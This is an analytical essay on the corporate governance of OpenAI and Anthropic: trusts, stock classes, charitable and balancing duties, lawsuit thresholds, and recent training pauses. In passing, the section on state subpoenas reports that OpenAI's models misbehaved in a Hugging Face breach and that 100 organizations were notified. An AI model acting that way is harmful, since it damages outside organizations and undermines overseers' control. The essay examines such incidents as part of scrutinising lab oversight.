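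While explaining a pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, still spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency." Part of the reason, he told reporters, was to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. Anthropic, a rival, said its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was actually stopping.

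OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI had released Astra by mid-September.

The slowdown counts in OpenAI's favor, because directors who believed that any lost time harmed the mission would not have accepted it. But it was short, and OpenAI resumed before finishing the work that was supposed to come first. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to write down the safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical without updating the framework, so the company was devising the safeguards as it went along. The group credits OpenAI with recognizing the problem and promising an update.

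If the SSC ordered the slowdown, it would be the clearest example yet of the nonprofit restraining the business. A slowdown ordered by managers would show that OpenAI's executives can put safety ahead of speed, but it would be little evidence that the nonprofit can make them do so. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose what, if anything, the committee did in response to the incidents.

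OpenAI's written safety policies have meanwhile become harder to understand. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and Europe. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the Preparedness Framework. For example, it mostly covers models deployed externally, while the older policy also covers models used inside the company. The newer policy also omits the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches certain critical capabilities. California's law penalizes a lab for breaking its own framework, and the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with that law is the newer one. The stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework therefore depend more on OpenAI's directors, and on the SSC's power to demand more than the thresholds require.

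The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its promises. In February 2026, it said OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law by releasing one of its coding models. OpenAI said that it was in compliance and that the wording of its framework was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). In September, the group said OpenAI had released Astra without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

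The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and *OpenAI Report Card* repeats this as fact. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

OpenAI has since proposed stricter practices. On 28 September, a month after restarting its own largest run, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On 16 November, the day California sued, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would begin evaluating its models and safeguards from inside the company. The SSC seems to lack a source of information that does not depend on managers deciding what the committee needs to know, and both steps could provide one.

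### The missing mission report

The PBC's first annual public report on its progress toward the mission was due around the end of October 2026, although the memorandum gives no exact date. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December.

Annual public reports improve on the reports to stockholders that Delaware law requires every two years. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the first annual report to define "safety and security" and to explain how the shared directors handle conflicts.

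The report could also help test the frontier argument. OpenAI has now delayed several models, some at the SSC's request. OpenAI could disclose how long each delay lasted, how the extra time improved safety, and whether rivals gained a lasting advantage. If OpenAI lost little influence from a delay of a few weeks, its directors would have less reason to resist the next one.

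## Anthropic: balancing under a trust, founders and public stockholders

Anthropic's directors must balance investors' returns against the interests of the people the company affects and the benefit named in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. This duty covers every decision they make, from setting the price of a subscription to responding to a test result suggesting that a model could help somebody build a weapon. Anthropic has no charity above it and no equivalent of OpenAI's mission-only rule, which requires directors to disregard investors' returns when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

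Anthropic put 846.8 million of its own shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth about $70 billion. They carry no votes on general matters, so the fund can give money away but has no say in how Anthropic builds AI. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and also appoints its directors, whereas at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial stake, appoints most of the directors.

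### A trust without beneficiaries

Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can complain if the trustees misuse it. The LTBT is a purpose trust, so its trustees hold their special class of Anthropic stock to advance a purpose instead. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the trust's purpose is the same as the company's.

This makes the trustees less single-minded than a charity's directors. Their job is to ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and the public benefit, with no instruction to put humanity first. In principle, a trustee who thought the board was neglecting investors would have a reason to act on that too, whereas the directors of the OpenAI Foundation may count investors' gains only as a means to the mission.

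Anthropic's prospectus also expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They elect and remove directors and give advice, and Anthropic must notify them before it takes certain major steps. Under the charter in force shortly before the listing, these steps included transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. Notice gives the trustees time to object but doesn't let them block these steps.

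Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model next week that the trustees think is dangerous. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could itself halt such a release at OpenAI, but Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them in time. The new directors would have the same balancing duty as the rest of the board, since a director's duty does not depend on who elected them. The trust's power is therefore mostly to pick directors with good judgment and to make the others worry about being replaced.

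The quality of the trustees matters a lot under this arrangement. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they must tell the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. The other current trustees are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs's appointment in October 2026 came as the planned listing was putting more pressure on the structure. One seat was empty at the time of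 the offering.

None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair. People with these backgrounds may be very good at noticing when a chief executive is evading a question, but they would find it harder to spot a badly designed safety test. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the original trustees.

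### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's own description of its capital and governance structure in the prospectus is "novel," and it takes a table to set out.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Any claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, including three of the seven board seats; all Class A shares together have 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
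| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | The same general matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The LTBT, which holds the only share | The other four board seats | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

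The Class F share gives the founders control of every general vote on which they agree. Each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, so together they own roughly a tenth of the company. If they give away the 80% of their equity they have pledged, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still have 50.1% of the general vote, because issuing stock or giving shares away does not dilute Class F.

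Outside investors have influence only in special circumstances. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split the same way as the Class A votes, so a dispute among the founders would leave the decision to other stockholders. The Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Until then, the founders and the trust together choose the whole board, as Anthropic told investors.

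The largest outside owners have even less say than public stockholders. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all of it Class N, according to Zinner. Google and six other companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought more Class N stock in a private sale alongside the offering.

This structure matters to the case for staying at the frontier mainly because the board could slow down without fear of losing a stockholder vote to impatient investors. Founders often defend special voting shares on these grounds. But the protection applies whatever the founders want. If they came to care more about winning than about safety, outside stockholders who disagreed could not outvote them either.

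The founders have large financial interests. A holding of 240 million shares was worth about $20 billion at $83 a share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, both sit on the board. Delaware law does not treat a director's ordinary stockholding as a conflict in a balancing decision, so they could vote on whether to delay a model while together holding about $40 billion of stock. The pledges would reduce what they stand to gain personally to about a fifth of that, or roughly $8 billion.

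### The seventh director

On paper, the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. It can choose three of them freely. It nominates the fourth, but can appoint or remove that director only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to the Associated Press.

The trust and the general vote each fill three seats, so the remaining director may have the deciding vote in any serious dispute. The trustees and the founders can each veto the choice of that director. They will presumably pick somebody both sides trust if they get along, but otherwise whoever already has the seat keeps it, and the trustees can replace only three directors, one short of a majority. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, likewise told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with the board "may not be able to remove a majority."

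A founder-controlled nominating committee would be unusual at a listed company. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to select a company's director nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company," in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic told investors that it is a controlled company. The founders' share therefore gives them more than half of the general vote and exempts Anthropic from a rule that would have kept them from helping to choose the seventh director.

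The trust's majority was shaky even before the listing. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, more than a year ahead of its deadline. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's influence, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether it really elects a majority. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May, and loops found that the trustees had still not filled the seat in early October. For about five months before the largest stock offering in history, the board therefore had three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders, with the chief executive breaking any tie.

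The trustees' main power is choosing directors, so they should probably not take that long to choose one, even though an empty seat is easy to fix and they may have been looking for the right person.

### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023, Anthropic explained that most changes to the trust would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It had also included "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic said it included these provisions because the trust was an experiment, and designers rarely get something like this right the first time.

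Outsiders could not check how large the supermajority was. The charter, which loops reviewed as it stood in October 2026, gave stockholders no way to override the trust. It allowed the trust's special stock to become ordinary stock only if the trustees agreed. The override had to be in the trust's agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The listing changed who holds this power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees, acting together, can now overrule the trust. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E. The founders already win general votes alone, so a separate class for employees makes sense only if some decisions also need the employees' approval, and changing the trust seems to be one of them.

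Under the 2023 design, stockholders could remove the trust if enough of them thought it was costing them money. Public stockholders cannot now do that by themselves, because all the Class A shares together carry less than half the general vote. Only the people who build the models and run the company can, and most of them presumably own stock in it.

OpenAI's staff and investors overruled its board in November 2023 without any legal right to do so. At Anthropic, the founders and staff could hold a vote instead of threatening to leave. Employees may well be a better check on the trustees than investors, because they know more about the models and many joined for the mission. But they also have the most to lose, in money and purpose, if the trustees stop the work, and they would be voting alongside their bosses.

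### Should investors have an override?

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI and Anthropic share a built-in conflict because each takes billions of dollars from investors who want a profit, then lets self-appointed individuals decide how much of that profit to sacrifice for humanity. They call the resulting tension "potentially unmanageable."

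The ice cream in the title refers to Ben & Jerry's, which also had guardians for its mission. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission, but the two sides later fell out badly over politics. Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the brand's activism. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have put such guardians over investors in a for-profit business. Ben & Jerry's arrangement failed spectacularly, OpenAI's broke down once, and Anthropic's had not yet been tested in a public market.

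Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. They worry that otherwise nobody could correct trustees who choose their own successors if those trustees misjudged the risks or simply enjoyed being important. Because a supermajority is hard to assemble, investors would probably not end the trust over a six-week delay, but they might if the trustees shut the business down for reasons that nobody else found convincing. Investors who know they have a way out may also be more willing to provide the money that frontier models require.

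Trustees are most useful when their decision costs stockholders a lot of money, but that is also when a supermajority against them is easiest to assemble. If the trustees replaced several directors to stop the release of a profitable model and the share price fell, an activist fund could buy shares, join with a few other large holders to end the trust, install managers who would release the model, and sell at a gain. Knowing this, the trustees might never challenge the board on anything important, and the trust would look healthy because nobody had needed to override it.

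How serious this worry is depends partly on how many separate holders it takes to reach the threshold, because three funds are easier to bring together than ten thousand current and former employees.

The deeper problem is that an override reflects investors' losses more than the public's. A delay costs investors money immediately, but they would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. So while their votes are good evidence that the trustees are losing money, they are poor evidence that the trustees are wrong about the danger.

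Fried and Reiter published in May 2026, before the listing. If Mowshowitz is right about the new terms, the feature of Anthropic that Fried and Reiter liked best is largely gone, and self-appointed trustees now answer to the founders and staff instead of investors.

### Holding back Claude in 2022

Anthropic decided not to release the first Claude in 2022, before this governance structure was in place. Its investment documents had included a forerunner of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, since 2021, but the committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. The founders held the model back on their own judgment, so the best early evidence of Anthropic's restraint does little to show whether the trust works.

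The balancing duty allowed the decision to wait. Directors could give their real reason, the fear of starting an arms race, which concerned people outside the company. The duty also required them to consider what waiting would cost stockholders, and Amodei later called the delay very expensive. The duty did not require them to wait, and the safe harbor would have protected informed directors just as well if they had released Claude that summer to get ahead of OpenAI.

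A charity's board would have had little to explain in 2022, unless the lab was running out of money for its research. The later releases would have been harder to justify. In 2023, the board could have argued that selling Claude would add little to the race, because rival models had nearly caught up, and would pay for safety work. That is a respectable argument about means, but it doesn't apply to March 2024, when Anthropic presented Claude 3 Opus as better than its peers. The charity would then have needed a new argument, with some evidence that leading the field did more for safety than following closely behind, whereas a board allowed to balance stockholders' interests with the mission could point to the revenue.

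### Giving up the promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling models as they become more dangerous. The February 2026 revision separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its place in safety research.

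This turns the frontier argument into a reason not to make binding promises. The argument has some force, since a pause that only changes which company is ahead may not make anyone safer. But that was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The main change by 2026 was that keeping the promise might soon require the company to give something up.

A PBC's board may approve such a revision. The old commitment was company policy, not part of the charter, and balancing required the directors only to consider how dropping it would affect stockholders and the people a dangerous model might hurt. The trust could not dictate the decision, because its appointees did not become a majority of the board until April.

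A charity's board would have had to show that dropping the promise served the purpose better than keeping it. It would also have had to consider compromises, such as keeping an absolute commitment for the gravest dangers or promising to pause for a fixed period while it tried to persuade its rivals to join. And it would have had to take account of anyone who gave money because of the original promise, as the trustees of the osteopathic college had to do with their donors. The board might still have reached the same answer, but "our competitors won't stop" would have been only part of its explanation.

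### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus warned buyers that the company may put its purpose ahead of short-term results. Companies with a public benefit in their charters have good reason to give this warning, because an investor who has read it can hardly claim to be surprised by a delay. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

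He thinks Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. That is a demanding condition. According to a report summarized by Fudan University, a collective pause would require well-funded labs in several countries to stop at the same time, under the same conditions, and let others verify that they had.

Amodei has proposed laws that would do some of this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles, including a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that builds better AI. If he is right, then until such a law holds everyone to the same limit, the company is pursuing what its chief executive wants governments to restrain.

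Balancing allows a board to do both, and to give stockholders' returns as one reason for not going first. A charity's board would have to compare more than two options, because there are many smaller steps between matching its rivals' speed and stopping altogether, such as delaying one training run or keeping a model inside the company for an extra month. The board would need some evidence that for these steps, too, the loss of influence would outweigh the gain in safety.

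A charity that meant to stop if AI became too dangerous would also have to justify its contracts, asking before it signed them whether it could still afford to stop. The final prospectus put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to Zinner. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, in addition to the $131 billion that Mowshowitz had counted before those sales. It can therefore afford to lose some months of growth, but it could not easily stop for years, whatever the founders' votes allow, because suppliers would still expect payment. Five of the seven companies in the private sale already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used its contractual rights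 to press for speed, and suppliers may never need to.

### The six-week delay

Amodei announced the delay in pretraining on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the shares began trading. It was to last at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay alongside Amodei's proposals for regulation. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

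He also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Smaller-scale research would continue.

These steps go further than the prospectus had led Mowshowitz to expect. Anthropic had said it would not slow down alone, but it did so briefly, within weeks of selling stock to the public. The delay also serves stockholders, because it was meant partly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole them would have Anthropic's most valuable product. The directors of a conventional company could have approved six weeks of security work for that reason alone. The alignment work is better evidence of restraint, though customers also prefer models that follow instructions.

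If rivals carry on, a six-week delay at one lab may do little to slow the field. It could still be worthwhile, because Anthropic's next model might be safer and harder to steal, and the main drawback would be some lost competitive position.

The balancing duty allowed Anthropic to delay and would also have allowed it to start on time. Directors had to consider the cost to stockholders, and the safe harbor would protect either choice if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest. Amodei writes that "we" made the decision, which could mean the managers, the board or both, so the delay is not clear evidence that the trust had any influence.

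A charity's board could have easily defended the delay, but starting again in January would be much harder to justify. Having decided that its security and alignment were not good enough to train the next model, the board would have to show that they had become good enough, or keep waiting. Anthropic's directors will face the same question, and they may also consider what another month would cost stockholders.

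## Who can enforce each duty, and whether the duties change conduct

If Anthropic's directors restarted training in January because another month's pause would cost too much, and gave no thought to the public, they would break the balancing duty. But only Anthropic stockholders who owned enough stock could sue them for it.

### The price of a lawsuit

Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%.

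Stockholders in a conventional company can bring derivative suits (suits on the company's behalf) however little they own, according to Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks. The minimum for PBCs has also become harder to avoid. The older text, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, but the current one covers every kind of suit over balancing, including those that stockholders bring in their own names.

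For a very large company, a stock market listing changes the minimum enormously.

| Company | Approximate value | 2% of that | Stock a plaintiff needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at its private valuation | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic at the $83 offering price | $1.4 trillion | $28 billion | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares |
| OpenAI's PBC, still unlisted | $852 billion | $17 billion | $17 billion |

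The OpenAI figure is the valuation Stan reported when the company filed for its own offering in June 2026. If OpenAI lists, its minimum will also drop to $2 million.

Before Anthropic's listing, even a co-founder with about 1.4% of the company could not have sued alone. Now 400 people with $5,000 of stock each could sue together. There should be many such holders, because Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The Public Benefit Fund has no general votes, but it could also sue because section 367 counts shares and their value.

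The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably could not sue the directors, because a court would have trouble valuing its single share, which has no claim on profits, at $2 million. Trustees who thought the board was neglecting the public would have to replace directors instead.

### What the plaintiff still has to get past

A plaintiff who owns enough stock to sue under Section 367 must still meet the usual conditions for derivative suits, including having been a stockholder when the board made the decision. Someone who first bought Anthropic stock on listing day therefore cannot bring a derivative suit over the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause, but could bring one over a decision in January 2027 to restart training.

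Stockholders who sue on the company's behalf must also first ask the board to bring the case itself, or show that at least half of the directors could not judge that request fairly. Plaintiffs often argue that directors could not be fair because they might have to pay damages. That argument is weak in a balancing case, because section 365(c) and the usual charter clause protect directors who have no conflict of interest from paying damages. A stockholder who believes the board ignored the public may therefore have to ask that same board to sue first.

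The next obstacle is the safe harbor, which ended the MPower case. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe what kind of company MPower was. A better complaint would need facts about how the directors treated each of the three interests. Morrison Foerster notes that a company generally has to produce its board minutes when stockholders ask for its records. At an AI lab, the minutes might show whether directors saw the misuse estimates for a model, or whether anybody asked how much influence the lab would lose by delaying. If two years of minutes contained nothing about the public benefit, a stockholder would have the kind of evidence the MPower plaintiffs lacked.

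Winning a suit would still bring an investor little money, because the directors would probably owe no damages and anything recovered in a derivative suit goes to the company. An investor who thinks a delay was too long stands to gain if the company speeds up, but one who wants more caution has mostly a moral reason to sue.

An advocacy group or a wealthy donor might have such a reason. They would be investing the $2 million, not spending it, although in a derivative suit they would have to remain stockholders until the case ended. For the first time, an outsider who cares about AI safety can buy the right to challenge Anthropic's board for an amount that many foundations could afford. The challenge would probably fail, but a court might make the company produce informative documents during the case.

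The people a model harms have no claim under this duty. Suppose criminals use Claude to shut down a hospital's computers, and the minutes show that Anthropic's directors never considered hospitals. Under section 365(b), the directors owed the hospital and its patients no duty to weigh their interests. The patients could not gain the right to sue under this duty by buying $2 million of stock afterward, because they were not stockholders when the board decided. They could sue for negligence or under product liability law, but they could bring the same claims against a conventional company.

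### Who can sue for a charity

Two attorneys general can enforce the OpenAI Foundation's charitable duty. Delaware's has authority because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. California's can act under a state law on supervising charities, and cites that law in the memorandum of understanding as the source of the office's power to protect charitable assets and make charities follow their founding documents. The law also covers charities from other states that operate or hold assets in California, as the Foundation does.

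A few private people can sue too. Three dissenting trustees brought the *Holt* case about the osteopathic college, so a director who thought the rest of the Foundation's board had abandoned the mission could try the same in California, though a court might decide that Delaware's rules govern because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. Musk reached a jury as a donor by arguing that his gifts had created a trust with specific terms. California's AG can also authorize a private person, called a relator, to sue in the state's name. But someone who uses ChatGPT, or is harmed by it, cannot sue the Foundation's directors merely as a member of "all of humanity."

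This leaves most enforcement to two attorneys general, who may decline to act, as California's did in *Holt*. Attorneys general have limited staff and spend much of their budgets on crime, consumer fraud and other matters. Delaware's review of a single transaction, OpenAI's restructuring, took more than a year, and the Delaware Department of Justice hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to help. Checking whether a lab's directors had good reason to release each new model would take experts in other fields, and the office would need them every few months.

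Under California's memorandum, Bonta's office can recover part of this cost. It may hire experts and charge the Foundation for them when it reviews matters that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission. The memorandum has no similar term for safety decisions, so the state would apparently have to pay for a study of whether OpenAI released a model too early.

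Political will is harder to measure. OpenAI's first numbered promise in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California, and according to the introduction, the company brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. Both AGs are elected, which gives them reasons to be careful with a large employer. An official who has approved a restructuring might also be slow to conclude that it isn't working.

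### Subpoenas after the July breach

The state response to the Hugging Face breach suggests that attorneys general will act against OpenAI once something has publicly gone wrong. On 24 August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena over what the office called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards." California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena around the start of October, demanding more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that OpenAI had by then notified 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models. California sued about six weeks later.

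Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that the Delaware Department of Justice had also acted, serving OpenAI with an investigative subpoena a year after approving the restructuring. Such a subpoena requires a company to hand over information, but it is not an accusation that anyone broke the law.

The Delaware investigation could matter more than the others to the charitable duty, because the state's AG represents the Foundation's beneficiaries and negotiated the mission-only rule. If her investigators obtained the records of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), they could find out whether anyone had told its members about the warning signs before the breach, and whether directors treated the decision to keep testing as a safety issue. If the directors did, investigators could ask how continuing was supposed to serve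 humanity. If nobody on either board knew about the tests, investigators could ask why the Foundation's directors had accepted so little information.

Charity law has not been the states' main tool. California's suit relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, and Alabama has no part in the restructuring agreements. The 42 states that began investigating OpenAI in June were concerned with user safety. As part of that investigation, New York subpoenaed records on advertising, personal data and the treatment of children and older people, according to Stan. A state could open most of these inquiries into an AI company with no public purpose in its charter.

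Charity law has had more effect on OpenAI's structure. Jennings disclosed her review of the original restructuring plan in a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's case, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). She influenced the result without joining Musk's side or filing her own suit.

### If OpenAI broke the restructuring agreements

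California's memorandum with OpenAI sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and sets no fines. Attorney General Rob Bonta could ask the court to order OpenAI to do what it had promised. If OpenAI never published the first report on the PBC's progress toward the mission, he would have a simple case, because he would not need to prove what a director had been thinking.

The Foundation would be the defendant in such a case, because it, not the PBC, made the agreement with California. Many of the promises concern what the PBC will do, so the Foundation would have to use its power over the PBC's directors to carry out a court order.

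A more serious breach could reopen the restructuring. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given his office accurate information and left out nothing material, and he reserved all of the state's rights. If he found that OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that the Foundation's directors had given up charitable assets improperly. Delaware's attorney general could bring a similar claim for the beneficiaries. A court could order compensation for the charity or, in an extreme case, remove directors. It would probably hesitate to unwind the deal, because investors have held and traded the new shares since October 2025. A public offering would make unwinding it harder.

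The Foundation could also sue the PBC's directors for failing to balance, since it owned 26% of the PBC at closing and section 367 requires only 2%. It could presumably enforce its contracts with the PBC too, for example if the company released a model after the SSC had refused approval. It could also sue over the mission-only rule. A stockholder with less than 2% might be able to enforce that rule as well, because it comes from the PBC's charter and section 367 applies to suits over the balancing duty. No court appears to have considered this.

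But the Foundation can replace directors it disagrees with, which is faster than suing them. The larger obstacle to a suit is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board and would have to approve a suit against themselves. If they refused, an attorney general could argue that the refusal breached their duty to the charity. An attorney general can therefore challenge the PBC's conduct indirectly, by questioning why the Foundation tolerates it. No attorney general can do this at Anthropic, because no charity controls the company.

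### Do the duties change what labs do?

Even a duty that nobody enforces could affect conduct if directors took it seriously. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, published a study of whether duties do affect conduct, by Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) compared OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all claim to build AI for humanity's benefit but have different legal forms. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a conventional corporation.

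The study describes these structures, compares them with what the companies have done, and looks for ways to enforce the missions. It uses differences between the companies and changes in their structures over time. If legal form had a strong effect, Anthropic and OpenAI should behave noticeably differently from Google, and OpenAI's behavior should have changed as its form changed.

Lévesque concludes instead that all three follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest." She attributes this largely to the cost of training and running models, which keeps the companies dependent on investors. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the prospectus she cites.

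The conclusion is too strong if we take "any" literally. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022 at considerable cost. The SSC requested two delays at OpenAI. Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had said in August it would slow model development. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on 30 November, 11 days after Lévesque's study came out, so the study could not have counted it.

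A defender of the study could argue that these delays were good business. Reuters called OpenAI "IPO-bound" when it slowed down, and a company about to sell shares would want to appear in control of its models. Anthropic's delay was partly meant to protect its most valuable property. This argument has some force, but almost any caution can eventually help a company's reputation, and if every delay counts as a financial decision, no delay could count against the study.

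The evidence better supports a narrower version of Lévesque's conclusion, that the labs will give up weeks or months of progress for safety but have not knowingly given up their place at the frontier. The possible exception is Anthropic in 2022, which changed course within about a year. A lab that accepts the frontier argument, and so believes it must lead in order to make AI safe, will accept small delays and refuse large ones. A lab that mainly wants money will do the same, so we cannot use this pattern to determine which kind of lab we are looking at.

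OpenAI's reversal in May 2025 is the best evidence that legal form matters. The two attorneys general who pressed for it had a say only because the nonprofit was a charity, whereas Anthropic needed no attorney general's permission to rearrange its classes of stock before its listing. The charity's duty therefore changed who controls OpenAI. It is less certain that the duty changed how OpenAI builds AI, since the public evidence for that is mostly Kolter's testimony about the two delays.

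### Three companies are too few

The effect of legal form on conduct would be hard to isolate even with a complete record of every decision. People who worry about AI safety are more likely to choose an unusual legal form, so their worry may explain both the form and the conduct. Anthropic's founders, who held back Claude before the trust existed, might have done the same as directors of a conventional company.

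The comparison with Google has a different problem. Google had a very profitable search business before it built its current models, so it needed investors' money less than OpenAI or Anthropic did. If Google behaved like OpenAI, legal form might have no effect, or OpenAI's form might have offset some of the pressure to raise capital. OpenAI's own history doesn't show whether legal form affects conduct either, because its costs and staff grew and it gained serious rivals while its form changed. The three companies also aren't independent examples, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

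A legal duty could also have effects that this kind of comparison would miss. Suppose a conventional lab under commercial pressure would delay a dangerous model by only two weeks, and a charitable duty would lengthen the delay to six. Comparing only whether the model was eventually released would show no difference. The comparison would also miss risky products that managers never proposed because they expected the SSC to refuse them.

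The pressure may also come from people the legal forms were not designed to restrain. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, applies the theory of "amoral drift" by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, which predicts that market pressure and lax legal limits will gradually destroy companies' social missions. The survey raises the possibility that AI companies solved the wrong problem by reducing their shareholders' power. At OpenAI in November 2023, the pressure that brought Altman back came from Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and from employees the company could not replace.

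If this is right, Anthropic's special classes of stock protect its directors from impatient investors but not from employees or suppliers who might push them to hurry. The balancing duty doesn't address that pressure either. It gives stockholders a right to sue but does nothing about an employee who threatens to join a rival if the company slows down.

In *Coming Soon*, the study's announcement, Lévesque (2026) expects the public listings to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, but also to give activists new tools as shareholders and under securities law. Investors who lose money because a listed company misled them about its safety practices may be able to sue without owning $2 million of stock. Such a suit would compensate the investors without reducing the danger to everyone else, but it would give the company a reason to describe its safety work accurately or to say less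 about it.

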